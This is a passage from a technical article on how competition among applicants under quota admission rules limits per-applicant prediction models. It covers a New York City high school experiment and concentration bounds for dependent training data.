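m = max over X of | ⋃ C(X) \ C(X ∪ {x′}) |, where the union runs over every possible newcomer x′

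Under a single ranking, the list always has one name on it, the lowest-ranked person who got in. A school that fills half its places by English score and then half by maths score is different. Suppose it has four places and five applicants:

| Applicant | English | Maths | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elif | 95 | 60 | In, on English |
| Femi | 85 | 50 | In, on English |
| Grace | 60 | 92 | In, on maths |
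| Hugo | 55 | 80 | In, on maths |
| Ines | 70 | 70 | Out |

If Jonas applies with 90 in English and 40 in maths, he takes an English place and Femi is rejected. If Kira applies instead with 40 in English and 90 in maths, she takes a maths place and Hugo is rejected. Each newcomer changes only one existing decision, but they change different ones, so the variability is 2.

No single ranking can reproduce these choices, because the school takes Hugo over Femi when Jonas is in the pool and Femi over Hugo when Kira is. Alva and Doğan prove that a quota rule follows a single ranking if and only if no two applicants ever swap priority between pools.

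Dong and colleagues reach the same boundary by proving that, among quota rules with instability 1, those with variability 1 are exactly the single rankings. With two places, suppose a and b swap priority, so that the programme rejects b from the pool {a, b, c} and a from the pool {a, b, d}. When only a and b apply, both get in. Adding c would then push out b, while adding d would push out a. Either could be displaced, so the variability is at least 2. For larger quotas, the proof replaces the members of one pool with those of the other, one at a time.

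Variability is a maximum, so a particular pool can have fewer people at risk than the rule's variability. If Femi had scored 85 in maths, Jonas would have moved her from the English places to the maths places, where she would have beaten Hugo. Kira would also have displaced Hugo, so he would have been the only person at risk.

### Rules built from several rankings

The English and maths school applies two rankings in sequence, and each fills its share of the places from the people still available. Dong and colleagues prove (Theorem 2) that a sequence of n rankings has variability between 1 and n. A newcomer either fails to get a place under the first ranking or pushes out the lowest person who had one. Either way, exactly one extra person moves on to the second ranking, where the same thing happens. Whoever leaves the school must have held the lowest place under one of the n rankings, so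 at most n people are at risk. The variability can be less than n, because applying the same ranking twice in a row is equivalent to applying it once to fill both shares of the places.

Many real programmes use such sequences to balance several aims. Doğan and colleagues describe how Boston's school district aims to give neighbourhood children priority for half of each school's seats. The order in which a school applies the rankings also affects who gets in. Suppose a school has one neighbourhood seat and one open seat. Two local children apply with scores of 90 and 70, and an outsider applies with a score of 80. If the school fills the neighbourhood seat first, the local child with 90 takes it and the outsider gets the open seat. If it fills the open seat first, the local child with 90 takes that one, and the local child with 70 gets the neighbourhood seat.

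Not every rule with instability 1 is a sequence of rankings, as Chambers and Yenmez (2018), in *On lexicographic choice*, proved. Dong and colleagues extend their bound to linear assignment problems, in which a programme has q distinct posts, rates every applicant's fit for each post, and picks the assignment with the highest total. Suppose a department has a theory post and an applied post:

| Applicant | Fit for theory | Fit for applied |
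|---|---|---|
| Alba | 9 | 8 |
| Bram | 7 | 3 |
| Chen | 4 | 5 |
| Dora | 3 | 7 |

If Alba, Bram and Chen apply, the best total is 15, with Bram in theory and Alba in applied. If Alba, Chen and Dora apply, it is 16, with Alba in theory and Dora in applied. Neither order of filling the posts works for both pools, because filling theory first would wrongly give Chen a job in the first pool, and filling applied first would wrongly give him one in the second.

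These rules still have instability 1. Suppose a newcomer's arrival led the department to hire Chen, whom it had rejected. Chen takes a post, its old holder moves to another post, that post's old holder moves on, and so on until somebody leaves. Everyone in this chain was already in the old pool, so if the reshuffle raises the total now, it would have raised it before, and the department would have made it then. This argument assumes there are no ties. The result also fits with auction theory. *Substitute Valuations* (Hajek, 2007) treats assignment problems as a special case of preferences with the substitutes property. Raising the price of some goods never makes a buyer with such preferences drop the others, and removing an applicant works like raising a price out of reach.

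The variability of an assignment rule is at most the number of different rankings among its posts. The department never drops an accepted applicant who suits another post better than that post's current holder does, because it would do better to move her there and drop the holder. So if several posts share the same ranking of applicants, only the lowest-ranked of their holders can be dropped.

Variability is one way to count the rankings a rule needs, and another count reverses the order of difficulty. *On capacity-filling and substitutable choice rules*, by Doğan, Doğan and Yıldız, starts from the fact that every substitutable quota rule can be written as a list of rankings, where the rule admits everyone in the pool who is top of at least one ranking. Taking the top two from a > b > c, for example, is the same as taking the top applicant from each of a > c > b and b > c > a. By this measure,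 rules that fill the quota from a single ranking are the most complicated, since they need the longest lists. Variability is the relevant count when the model has one score and one cutoff.

### What each model can represent

Dong and colleagues apply these results to the two standard kinds of model in their Proposition 1. A per-unit model gives an applicant the same answer in every pool, so it can represent only rules with instability 0 and cannot represent a quota rule.

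A top-q model can represent a quota rule if the rule follows a single ranking, which means its instability and variability are both 1. The model's scores rank the applicants, and any ranking of finitely many applicants can be written as scores, so taking the q highest scores is the same as taking the q highest-ranked applicants. Neither a top-q model nor an applicant-by-applicant model can represent a rule with instability or variability above 1.

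This limitation applies to any score function, from a weighted sum of two grades to a neural network with billions of weights, as long as it scores applicants one by one and the programme applies a single cutoff. More training data doesn't help, but changing the form of the model does. For the English and maths school, a model that has one score for each subject and fills the places in the same order as the school is exact and hardly more complicated.

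### How far the result reaches

Proposition 1 makes no assumption about which pools are likely, so it holds however applicants choose where to apply. But a model fails if it makes even one mistake in one conceivable pool, so the proposition does not show how often a model is wrong.

The two questions can have very different answers. The famous duo rule has the highest instability possible with two places, but if Nora and Omar apply together in only one year in fifty, a top-q model based on the ordinary ranking makes no errors in the other forty-nine. A single ranking has the lowest instability a quota allows, yet a per-unit model of it left a third of the places empty when the pool shrank from 1,000 to 667 applicants.

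The harm from variability above 1 can also be small or large. Suppose 1,000 applicants compete for 100 places, 50 filled by English score and then 50 by maths score, and the two scores are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. In a typical year, a score of about 0.95 in either subject is enough. A top-q model can rate each applicant by how far their score in their better subject is above or below the usual cutoff. The real cutoffs vary separately from year to year, while the model can only raise or lower both together. It still gives only about 4 of the 100 places to the wrong people, so about 8 of the 1,000 labels are wrong.

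Now suppose 100 more people apply, all with English scores above 0.95 but ordinary maths scores. The real English cutoff rises to about 0.983, while the maths cutoff hardly moves. The model raises both to about 0.975, and about 21 of the 100 places go to the wrong people, although label accuracy is still 96%. The school's rule, its variability and the model are the same in both years.

The theory also treats a programme as a fixed function of the application files. If a committee uses an interview that is missing from the data, or if two readers would disagree about the same file, no top-q model will match the labels exactly, even when the programme tries to follow one ranking. These errors do not come from competition, and low variability does not rule them out.

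A model that scores applicants one at a time may fail to reproduce a committee's choices and still choose a good group. Kleinberg and Raghu (2015), in *Team Performance with Test Scores*, study how good a team of k people can be when an organiser scores candidates individually and takes the k highest scorers. If only the team's best performance counts, as in a contest, choosing candidates by average performance can produce a poor team. Suppose a team has ten places, some candidates always score 1.1, and others score 10 one time in ten and 0 otherwise. The steady candidates have the higher average, but the best score in a team of ten of them is 1.1, while the best score in a team of ten erratic candidates averages 6.5. For contests like this, Kleinberg and Raghu prove that scoring each candidate by the expected best of k attempts always gives a team within a constant factor of the best possible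 one. They also prove that no individual test can guarantee this for some goals that reward complementary skills or good interaction between members.

Proposition 1 also does not limit models that take the whole pool as input. A program that applies the school's rule to the right pool makes no mistakes, however unstable the rule is.

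## A test on New York City high school admissions

Dong and colleagues measured how often a top-q model errs on real pools using data from New York City's public high schools, most of which publish their rules for choosing students. Eighth-graders send the city a ranked list of programmes (at most twelve in the years studied), and the city runs deferred acceptance on all the lists at once. The data cover the general-education match, with 58,500 students in 2021 and 57,331 in 2022.

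Students do not compete for every programme they list. If a student lists programmes A, B and C in that order and ends up at B, then A rejected her, B accepted her and C never considered her. Dong and colleagues count her as an applicant to A and B only. *Rules, Choice, and Chance* (2026), a study of student welfare in school matching, counts the city's applicants the same way.

The experiment started with 587 programmes that existed in both years and used one of three common types of rule. Of these, 573 took at least one student in each year, but only 199 also rejected at least one in each year. The other 374 had room for everyone who competed for them in at least one of the years. The results therefore describe only the third or so of programmes that took some students and rejected others in both years. Those 199 programmes received 107,128 applications in 2021 and 104,501 in 2022, or about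 530 per programme each year.

### Labels from a simulator

Dong and colleagues ran each pool through a simulator, a program that applies the published rules, and used its decisions as labels instead of the offers that students received. They adapted the simulator from one that Kenny Peng and colleagues had built to study how the city's students choose schools. Its inputs are a pool and a number of places, which Dong and colleagues inferred from the real offers.

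Real offers would have mixed several effects together. Some programmes changed their rules between the two years, so a model trained on 2021 offers would fail in 2022 partly because the rule was different. Real offers also exist for only one pool per year, while a simulator can label any pool, including one in which a tenth of the applicants are new. It can also apply a different rule to the same applicants. Many of the city's most selective programmes use the same type of rule, so comparing rule types using real offers would partly compare levels of selectivity.

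The simulator follows the 2022 rules. Its decisions matched the real outcomes 98.79% of the time for 2022 and 91.47% for 2021. The 2022 errors come from criteria missing from the data, such as priority for the siblings of current students and the children of teachers. The match is worse for 2021 because some programmes that year ranked students by raw grades or set their own grade bands.

### Programme types and invented rules

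Each of the 199 programmes fills its places from one or more rankings applied in sequence. The rankings use grades, neighbourhood, whether the student already attends the school, and a lottery number that breaks ties. Screened and Open programmes have a single ranking and differ only in that Open programmes ignore grades. Ed. Opt. (educational option) programmes are meant to admit a mix of academic levels, so they have one ranking for each of three grade bands, with students from that band at the top. Some programmes of each type also reserve places under the city's Diversity in Admissions initiative, which doubles their number of rankings.

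| Programme type | Programmes | Rankings | Variability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screened or Open | 75 | 1 | 1 |
| Screened or Open, with diversity places | 20 | 2 | 2 |
| Ed. Opt. | 99 | 3 | 3 |
| Ed. Opt., with diversity places | 5 | 6 | 6 |

All of these rules have instability 1. Their variability equals the number of rankings, the maximum under Theorem 2, because in some pools a newcomer from each group would push out a different student.

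Dong and colleagues applied six admission rules to every programme's applicants, which gave 1,194 pairings of a rule with a programme. The six were the Screened, Open and Ed. Opt. rules, each with and without half of the places reserved for diversity.

Every programme in the data has an instability of 1, so the test also uses three invented rules. Two have no quota and an instability of 0. One accepts every student whose lottery number, scaled to run from 0 to 1, is below 0.5. The other sets the limit at 0.7 for students with high grades, 0.5 for medium grades and 0.3 for low grades.

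The third invented rule has instability 5. It admits students from the high and low grade bands in pairs, and the number of places it reserves for these pairs rises and falls in cycles as the number of high and low applicants grows. One new applicant can change that number by at most two. In the worst case, the new applicant takes one student's place and also cuts the paired places by two, so two more students lose their places and two whom the programme had rejected get in.

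### Training and mixed pools

Dong and colleagues trained a separate logistic regression on the 2021 pool for each pairing of a rule with a programme. Logistic regression computes a weighted sum of the features and converts it into a score between 0 and 1. They used L2 regularisation, a penalty on the sum of the squared weights that keeps the weights small. Each model received only the features that its rule uses, in a convenient form, such as a flag for "first priority" instead of a home borough. They wanted the 2021 labels to be almost perfectly learnable, so that a complicated rule could not explain later mistakes. Each model then accepted the q students with the highest scores.

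For testing, they built eleven kinds of pool for each programme, raising the share of 2022 applicants from 0% to 100% in steps of 10%, with 2021 applicants making up the rest. The simulator generated new labels for every pool, and they averaged accuracy over 10 random draws.

They also adjusted the number of places so that the share of applicants who got in stayed the same in every pool. This excludes the error that left a third of the places empty in the earlier example, where the pool shrank but the quota didn't. Any loss of accuracy therefore comes from a change in who applied.

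### Accuracy falls even on familiar applicants

As 2022 applicants replaced 2021 applicants, accuracy stayed roughly constant for the rules with instability 0, fell for those with instability 1, and fell more steeply for the rule with instability 5. Two sentences in the paper's results section reverse this relationship, and one attributes the steeper decline to "more stable choice functions". The published version's abstract matches the results, reporting larger drops for rules that are "less stable and more variable".

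Among the rules with instability 1, accuracy fell further when variability was higher. It barely fell for rules with variability 1, as Proposition 1 would suggest. Accuracy differed little between variability 3 and variability 6. Dong and colleagues suspect this is because variability describes the worst possible pool, and real pools are not that bad.

Accuracy also fell on the 2021 applicants, whom the models had seen in training. Ordinary distribution shift would not cause this. Suppose a model classifies 99% of familiar cases and 85% of new ones correctly. On an even mixture of the two, its overall accuracy drops to 92%, but its accuracy on the familiar cases stays at 99% because their labels haven't changed. Under a quota, those labels can change when new applicants join the pool.

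Suppose, for example, that an invented Ed. Opt. programme has 30 places for each of three grade bands, and that 100 students from each band apply in 2021. Ignoring neighbourhood and other priorities, a student in any band gets in with a lottery number below about 0.30, and the model learns this cutoff. In 2022 there are again 300 applicants, but 150 have high grades, 100 medium and 50 low, so the real cutoffs are 0.20, 0.30 and 0.60. The top-q model still accepts the 90 lowest lottery numbers, whatever the band. It wrongly accepts 15 high-band students and wrongly rejects 15 low-band students, so 30 of its 300 labels are wrong. A high-band student with the number 0.25 would get in with the 2021 applicants but not with the 2022 applicants, and the model would accept her in both years.

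The models' accuracy on the 2022 applicants also depended on the mixture, falling as their share of the pool grew. When only a few 2022 applicants join a pool of 2021 applicants, the real cutoffs stay close to the ones the models learned, so most of the predictions for the 2022 applicants are also correct.

### Robustness checks

Dong and colleagues repeated the experiment with the years reversed, training on 2022 and testing on 2021, and again with every pool fixed at the same size and number of places. The pattern was the same both times. It also held when they removed the priorities for neighbourhood and for continuing students, which affect who gets in without adding to instability or variability.

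Another check replaced top-q prediction with a fixed threshold. Accuracy dropped for every rule, and it dropped especially far for Screened programmes because of grade inflation. In 2022 more than half of all students fell into the top grade band, and most students had the highest possible grade, so a fixed threshold learned from 2021 accepts far too many of them. A top-q model does better because it still ranks students by grade band and then by lottery number, and stops when the places run out.

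The other check replaced logistic regression with gradient-boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees. Dong and colleagues constrained the trees so that a better grade band, for example, could never lower a student's score. Accuracy for Screened programmes again fell sharply. In a logistic regression, a slightly better lottery number always raises the score slightly, but a tree can give a range of lottery numbers the same score. If nearly everyone in the top band got in during 2021, separating those students by lottery number does little to improve the trees' fit. A year later, when the top band is overfull, the lottery number decides most of the outcomes.

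In both checks, the rules with variability 1 and 2 lost much more accuracy than their low variability would suggest. Variability alone therefore doesn't predict how fast a model will decay, although it did in the main experiment, where the model ranked applicants finely and recomputed its cutoff for each pool. With fixed thresholds, the expected order still roughly held once Dong and colleagues excluded the Screened rules.

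They also generated synthetic applicants, drawing grade bands and diversity status from distributions based on the real pools, with added noise. The main results broadly held on this data. Even when they drew the training and test pools from the same distribution, so that there was no shift between "years", accuracy fell substantially for the rules with higher variability and instability.

Chance alone makes pools differ, so this result is less surprising than it may look. In the invented Ed. Opt. programme, suppose each applicant is equally likely to belong to any of the three bands, and nothing changes between the years. The number of applicants in each band with a lottery number below 0.30 is 30 on average, with a standard deviation of about 5. The real cutoffs therefore move separately, as at the English and maths school. A model that had learned the first year's cutoffs perfectly would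 get about 15 of the second year's 300 labels wrong, half as many as in the year when the grade mix changed. It would get none wrong under a single ranking.

### Limits of the experiment

The simulator generates the labels, so the experiment measures how well a model predicts the results of a known rule when the applicants change, not how well anyone could predict real offers. Rule changes and missing data also make real offers hard to predict, and Dong and colleagues deliberately left them out. Their results are good evidence that competition alone can reduce accuracy, but weaker evidence of how much of a real forecaster's error comes from competition.

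The evidence about instability is weaker than the evidence about variability, because the variability comparison uses rules that real programmes follow, while the instability comparison also includes three that no programme uses. Dong and colleagues designed the rule with instability 5 so that the number of paired places would fluctuate, and its steep decline may be partly due to that design. High instability alone need not cause many errors, as the famous duo rule showed.

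Applying each rule to each programme's real applicants also ignores changes in who applies. If an Open programme started to select by grades, different students would list it, and the simulator can't predict which ones.

The experiment also mixes two years of applicants at each programme in isolation, so it misses the effects of the match linking programmes. *Rules, Choice, and Chance* describes how the city draws one lottery number per student and uses it at every programme, so a student who is rejected from one programme because of a bad number has the same bad number at the next.

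The two years of data also include only one real change of applicant pool, and that change came with an unusual jump in grades. The reversed run uses the same two years, so it isn't an independent test.

### Later evidence from the same match

No independent group seems to have replicated or criticised the experiment in print. Student records are confidential, and researchers need a sponsor inside the city's education department to use them. However, Dong and colleagues released their code and the synthetic data generator.

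The closest later study, *Personalized Recommendations Without Inducing Congestion* (Chiang, Peng and colleagues, 2026), comes from an overlapping group at Cornell University working with the city's school system. Their simulator of the 2024–25 match reproduced that year's results with 98.2% accuracy, but its accuracy on the following year's match was only 88.6%. They could not determine the cause, but they suggest changes in the number of places and gaps in the data on which students come from low-income families. The simulator takes the whole pool into account, so this loss of accuracy is in addition to the one that Dong and colleagues isolated.

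Chiang and colleagues also measured how much the applicants changed. For 15 programmes, they calculated how many students they could encourage to apply while each programme still accepted 95% of the students whom the city's forecasting tool rated at least 99% likely to get in. When they replaced the 2024–25 applicants with the 2025–26 applicants and kept the simulated rules fixed, the number they could encourage fell to zero at 4 of the 15 programmes, because applications there had risen. At the other 11, the numbers went up and down with little net change. An average over many programmes, like the ones Dong and colleagues report, could hide a few programmes where predictions fail badly.

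In a simulation with the 2024–25 data, admission to some programmes became less certain when many applicants acted on the same advice. The simulation recommended 56 high-performing programmes to students who lived nearby and had at least a 99% chance of getting in, and some of these students added one recommended programme to the top of their list. When 20% did so, 7 of the 56 programmes accepted fewer than 80% of the applicants who had started with at least a 99% chance. When 50% did so, the number of such programmes rose to 15.

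## Why dependent examples count for fewer than their number

The New York experiment measured what happens to predictions when the applicants change. The independence assumption also makes averages settle down as data accumulate, and competition affects this too. An admissions office with records of 10,000 past applicants could use Hoeffding's inequality to estimate a model's error rate to within about 1.4 percentage points if the applicants were independent. But the records may come from only ten admission rounds, and the applicants in each round faced the same committee, exam and rivals.

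### The variance of an average

Suppose that n losses each have variance σ² and that every pair of them has the same correlation r. Independent losses have a correlation of 0, and identical copies have a correlation of 1. The variance of the sum adds up the n variances and the covariances of all n(n−1) ordered pairs, each of which is rσ²:

Var(sum) = nσ² + n(n−1)rσ²

Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

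Var(average) = (σ²/n) · (1 + (n−1)r)

The average of n independent losses has variance σ²/n. A correlation of r between every pair of losses multiplies this variance by 1 + (n−1)r, which survey statisticians call the design effect. Dividing n by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent examples that would give an equally precise average.

A correlation too weak to notice in any one pair can still matter, because the formula multiplies it by n − 1. With r = 0.01, a thousand losses have a design effect of about 11 and count for about 91 independent ones. Collecting more hardly helps, since the effective sample size cannot exceed 1/r, which is 100 here. In the copied coin toss, r is 1, so the effective sample size is 1 however many copies there are.

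### Ten pools of a thousand

Suppose the 10,000 records come from ten pools of 1,000 applicants. A model errs on 20% of applicants on average, but its error rate varies from pool to pool with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. Given a pool's error rate, the errors within that pool are independent.

An analyst who ignored the pools would compute the variance of one loss as 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. The standard error (the standard deviation of the average) would be √(0.16/10,000) = 0.004, so the analyst would report an error rate of 20%, give or take 0.8 points.

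Two applicants from the same pool share that pool's error rate, so the covariance of their losses equals the variance of the rate, 0.05² = 0.0025. The correlation is 0.0025/0.16, or about 0.0156, and the design effect is 1 + 999 × 0.0156 = 16.6. The correct standard error is 0.004 × √16.6, or about 0.016, four times the naive one. The 10,000 applicants therefore estimate the error rate about as precisely as 600 independent ones would.

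The number of pools matters much more than the number of applicants in each. With the same 10,000 applicants and the same variation between pools, the results would be:

| Pools | Applicants per pool | Design effect | Effective sample size | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 1 | 10,000 | 0.0040 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 1.14 | 8,767 | 0.0043 |
| 100 | 100 | 2.5 | 3,926 | 0.0064 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 16.6 | 602 | 0.0163 |
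| 1 | 10,000 | 157 | 64 | 0.0502 |

An analyst can get the right standard error without estimating r. Because the ten pools are independent of one another, the analyst can compute the error rate in each pool, take the standard deviation of the ten rates (about 0.052) and divide it by √10, which again gives about 0.016. With only ten rates, though, the estimated standard deviation is rough and could easily be off by a quarter.

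This method fails entirely with a single pool, because nobody can learn from one pool how much pools vary. The last row of the table is correct only because the example stated the amount of variation.

A known variance also gives a guarantee through Chebyshev's inequality, which Seldin derives. The chance that a quantity lies ε or more from its mean is at most its variance divided by ε². Unlike Hoeffding's inequality, this bound doesn't require independence, as long as the variance is correct. For the ten pools, it puts the average within 0.073 of the true error rate with 95% confidence.

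### Dependency graphs

Analysts often don't know how strong the correlations are, but they do know which examples could have affected each other. Zhang and Amini (2022), in *Generalization bounds for learning under graph-dependence*, survey guarantees that need only this weaker knowledge. (A different line of work, on mixing and Dobrushin conditions, measures the strength of the dependence.)

A dependency graph has one point for each example and lines between some of the points. Any two separate groups of examples with no line between them must be independent, but examples joined by a line may also be independent. A graph with every possible line is therefore valid for any dataset but useless, so analysts look for a valid graph with as few lines as possible.

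Checking examples two at a time can miss dependence among three or more. If you toss two fair coins and record, as a third result, whether they match, any two of the three results are independent, but the first two together determine the third. A dependency graph with no lines between the three results would therefore be wrong.

For the ten admission pools, the natural graph has ten separate clusters, with a line between every two applicants in the same cluster.

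### Janson's inequality

Hoeffding's proof fails for dependent data because the mean of exp(λS), where S is the sum of the terms, no longer factors into a product. Janson (2002), in *Large Deviations for Sums of Partly Dependent Random Variables*, avoids this problem by splitting S into parts whose terms are independent, a method Hoeffding had used in special cases.

If we colour the points of the graph so that no line joins two points of the same colour, examples of the same colour are independent. In the ten pools, we can give one colour to the first applicant of each pool, another to the second applicant of each, and so on. This takes 1,000 colours, each given to ten applicants.

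Suppose there are k colours with n/k examples each, and let S₁, …, S_k be the parts of the sum. Because the exponential function is convex,

exp(λS) ≤ (1/k) · Σ exp(λk·S_j)

Within each S_j the terms are independent, so the splitting step works again. Each of its n/k terms contributes a factor of at most exp(λ²k²/8), so the mean of exp(λk·S_j) is at most exp(λ²kn/8). For independent data the exponent was λ²n/8, so dependence has made it k times as large. The rest of Hoeffding's proof goes through with λ = 4ε/k and gives

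P( R(f) − R̂(f) ≥ ε ) ≤ exp(−2nε²/k)

The n examples are therefore worth at least n/k independent ones.

The smallest possible k is the chromatic number of the graph. Janson's inequality uses the fractional chromatic number χ_f, which can be slightly smaller because an example can belong partly to several groups. Suppose five towns lie around a lake, and only neighbouring towns' results depend on each other. Colouring the towns takes three colours. Five pairs of towns are not neighbours, and each town belongs to two of these pairs. Giving every pair a weight of one half therefore covers each town exactly once, and the weights add up to 2.5, which is χ_f. When χ_f is hard to compute, the largest number of lines at any point, plus one, can replace it, but the bound is then looser.

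### A guarantee for the model that training picks

Janson's inequality covers one model fixed in advance. To cover whichever model training selects, Nicolas Usunier and colleagues adapted Rademacher complexity. Their version measures how well the models match random labels separately on each independent group of examples and adds up the results. As Zhang and Amini explain, the proof again swaps examples with an imaginary second sample, which requires independence among the examples in each sum. With probability at least 1 − δ, every model in the class satisfies

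R(f) ≤ R̂(f) + 2ℜ* + √( χ_f · ln(1/δ) / (2n) )

where ℜ* is the adapted complexity and the loss lies between 0 and 1. For linear models with bounded weights, ℜ* is at most a constant times √(χ_f/n), so dependence inflates both added terms by the same factor.

The last term, which sets the level of confidence, doesn't depend on the models at all. For 10,000 examples at 95% confidence, it has these values:

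| Structure of the data | χ_f | n/χ_f | Confidence term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent examples | 1 | 10,000 | 0.012 |
| Houses on a street | 5 | 2,000 | 0.027 |
| 100 separate pools of 100 | 100 | 100 | 0.122 |
| 10 separate pools of 1,000 | 1,000 | 10 | 0.387 |
| One pool | 10,000 | 1 | 1.22 |

In Zhang and Amini's street example, each house's price depends on local conditions at that house and at the two houses on each side. Prices five or more houses apart are then independent, so five colours are enough. For a single pool, the term exceeds 1. An error rate can't exceed 1 anyway, so the guarantee adds nothing.

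The graph bound is informative when the dependence is as bad as the graph allows. Suppose a doctor has 100 sick and 900 healthy patients, and a program learns to score patients by comparing each sick one with each healthy one. This gives 90,000 comparisons, but each patient appears in many of them. Zhang and Amini show that χ_f is the size of the larger group, here 900, so the comparisons count as 90,000/900 = 100 independent ones, the number of sick patients.

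Researchers still extend these tools. *Understanding Generalization in Node and Link Prediction* (2025) uses the chromatic number to bound prediction errors on networks, and *Sharper Risk Bound for Multi-Task Learning with Multi-Graph Dependent Data* (2025) uses fractional covers to bound the errors of models that learn several tasks at once.

The Rademacher bound still assumes that every example, on its own, follows the same distribution. R(f) is still the expected loss on a new example independent of the training data. In admissions, the new example is an applicant in a future pool of the same kind. If the pools grow or the applicants improve, the bound doesn't apply, however many independent pools the analyst has.

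### Stability and McDiarmid's inequality

Bounds that hold for a whole class of models can be very loose when the class is rich. Another approach is to analyse the training algorithm. An algorithm is uniformly stable with constant β if removing any one training example changes the trained model's loss on any example by at most β. (This is unrelated to stable matchings or the instability of a choice function.) For many standard methods, including some that penalise large weights, β shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of training examples.

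Hoeffding's inequality isn't enough to turn this into a guarantee, because it handles sums in which each example affects only its own term. The guarantee must bound the gap between the trained model's risk and its training error, and every example affects the trained model and, through it, every loss in the average.

McDiarmid's inequality covers this case. It applies to any function g of n independent examples, provided that changing example i alone changes g by at most some amount cᵢ:

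P( g − E[g] ≥ t ) ≤ exp( −2t² / Σcᵢ² )

Hoeffding's inequality is the special case in which g is a sum. Replacing one example means removing it and adding another, so it changes the risk by at most 2β. It changes the training error by at most 2β + 1/n, where the 1/n comes from the replaced example's own loss. For the gap between risk and training error, each cᵢ is therefore 4β + 1/n.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2019) extended the inequality to dependent data in *McDiarmid-Type Inequalities for Graph-Dependent Variables and Stability Bounds*. They merge examples into groups until the graph of groups is a forest, a graph with no loops. They then compute the forest complexity Λ, which replaces n in the bound. If no lines connect the groups, Λ is the sum of their squared sizes, so it is n for independent examples and 10 × 1,000² for the ten pools.

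Merging can do better than colouring when only part of the data is dependent. Zhang (2021), in *When Janson meets McDiarmid*, considers nine examples, where three may depend on one another and the other six are each independent of all the rest. Under Janson's inequality, the nine count as three independent examples, because the three dependent ones need three colours. Zhang's refinement raises this to four. Merging the three into one group gives Λ = 3² + 6 = 15, so the nine count as 9²/15 = 5.4.

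The resulting guarantee for a trained model is

R ≤ R̂ + 2β′(Δ + 1) + (4β + 1/n) · √( Λ · ln(1/δ) / 2 )

Here Δ is the largest number of lines meeting at any point, and β′ is the largest stability constant for samples with up to Δ examples removed. The term 2β′(Δ + 1) arises because a training example's neighbours also carry information about it, so making the model independent of that example requires removing the example and all its neighbours.

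Suppose β is 1/n and there are 10,000 examples. At 95% confidence, the gap is at most about 0.06 for independent data and 0.25 for the street of houses. For the ten pools, the bound is above 2, which is too large to be useful.

### What a quota does to the average

Janson warned that his method gives needlessly loose bounds when dependencies are weak, because it uses only the fact that some variables are independent. In the extreme case of a quota, every applicant in a pool is linked to every other. The dependency graph then connects every pair and the bound gives no useful guarantee, even though the links are very weak and mostly help the analyst.

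Take a pure lottery in which n applicants compete for q places, and let p = q/n. Each label has variance p(1−p). The labels always add up to q, so their sum has zero variance. Setting the formula for the variance of a sum to zero gives

np(1−p) + n(n−1)·r·p(1−p) = 0, so r = −1/(n−1)

With this correlation, the design effect of the labels is exactly 0, and the average label is q/n every time.

A model's errors are not the same as the labels, so they need their own calculation. Suppose a model picks m of the n applicants as winners before the lottery takes place, and A of its picks win. It wrongly accepts m − A applicants and wrongly rejects q − A, which makes m + q − 2A errors. A follows the hypergeometric distribution, which describes how many marked balls turn up when someone draws m balls from an urn without putting any back. Its variance is m(n−m)p(1−p)/(n−1), so

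Var(errors) = 4m(n−m)p(1−p)/(n−1)

If each applicant instead won independently with probability p, the variance would be np(1−p). The ratio of the two variances is 4m(n−m)/(n(n−1)). It is largest when the model picks half of the applicants, but is still only n/(n−1), or 1.001 for a pool of 1,000.

The quota usually makes the average more precise. If 1,000 people enter a lottery for 100 places and the model picks 100 of them, it makes 180 errors on average. The standard deviation of the number of errors is 5.7 under the quota and 9.5 with independent draws. With ten such lotteries, the error rate has a standard error of 0.0018 and a 95% margin of about 0.003. The graph bound gave a margin of 0.387, more than a hundred times as wide.

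The quota makes some of the model's errors negatively correlated and others positively correlated. When one of the model's picks wins, its other picks become less likely to win, so errors among the picks are negatively correlated. The applicants it rejected also become less likely to win, so the model is more likely to be right about them, and errors on picks are positively correlated with errors on rejections. The positive and negative correlations nearly cancel when the model picks half of the pool, and otherwise the negative ones outweigh the positive.

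### Hoeffding's result for sampling without replacement

The lottery has a guarantee as well as a small variance. Since every applicant has the same chance, the labels of the model's m picks are a random sample, drawn without replacement, from a list of n labels containing q ones. Hoeffding (1963) proved a comparison between sampling with and without replacement, which Bardenet and Maillard (2015) restate in *Concentration inequalities for sampling without replacement*. For any continuous convex function f, the mean of f(sum) for draws without replacement is at most its mean for the same number of draws with replacement. The exponential function is convex and draws with replacement are independent, so this comparison replaces the splitting step, and the rest of the usual proof follows.

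Serfling (1974) sharpened the result to reflect how much of the population the sample covers. For m draws from a list of n, his bound replaces m with m/(1 − (m−1)/n), so the guarantee improves quickly as the sample approaches the whole list. Applied to the lottery, it gives

P( error rate is ε or more above its mean ) ≤ exp( −n³ε² / (2m(n−m+1)) )

This bound is loosest when m is about n/2, where it nearly equals Hoeffding's bound for n independent examples. For 1,000 applicants, 100 places and 100 picks, the margin at 95% confidence is 0.023, compared with 0.039 for 1,000 independent examples.

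The same mathematics applies when every unit already has a label and chance decides only which labels the analyst sees. *Explicit Learning Curves for Transduction and Application to Clustering and Compression* (Derbeko, El-Yaniv and Meir, 2004) studies a learner in this setting that also sees every unit's features in advance. The number of errors a fixed model makes on the drawn units is again hypergeometric. The paper finds that bounds derived directly for sampling without replacement, such as Serfling's, are tighter than those obtained through Hoeffding's comparison with sampling with replacement.

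### Programmes that rank applicants

Most selective programmes rank their applicants, so applicants do not all have the same chance of being selected. McDiarmid's inequality still gives a guarantee if the applicants are independent draws from one population, the choice function is fixed and a per-unit model is chosen in advance. The guarantee depends on the choice function's instability d, the largest number of existing decisions that one new applicant can change.

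Replace one applicant with another. Removing the old one changes at most d of the other applicants' results, and adding the new one changes at most d more. Including the replaced applicant, the number of errors changes by at most 2d + 1, so

P( error rate is ε or more below its mean ) ≤ exp( −2nε² / (2d+1)² )

Any quota rule with instability 1 therefore makes n applicants in one pool worth at least n/9 independent ones. Under a single ranking, a replacement changes at most one other person's result, which raises this bound to n/4. For one pool of 10,000 applicants, the margin at 95% confidence is 0.024 under a single ranking, 0.037 under any rule with instability 1, and 0.135 under a rule with instability 5, such as the invented rule from the New York experiment. The graph bound for the same pool was 1.22. Rules with an instability near their quota may get no useful guarantee.

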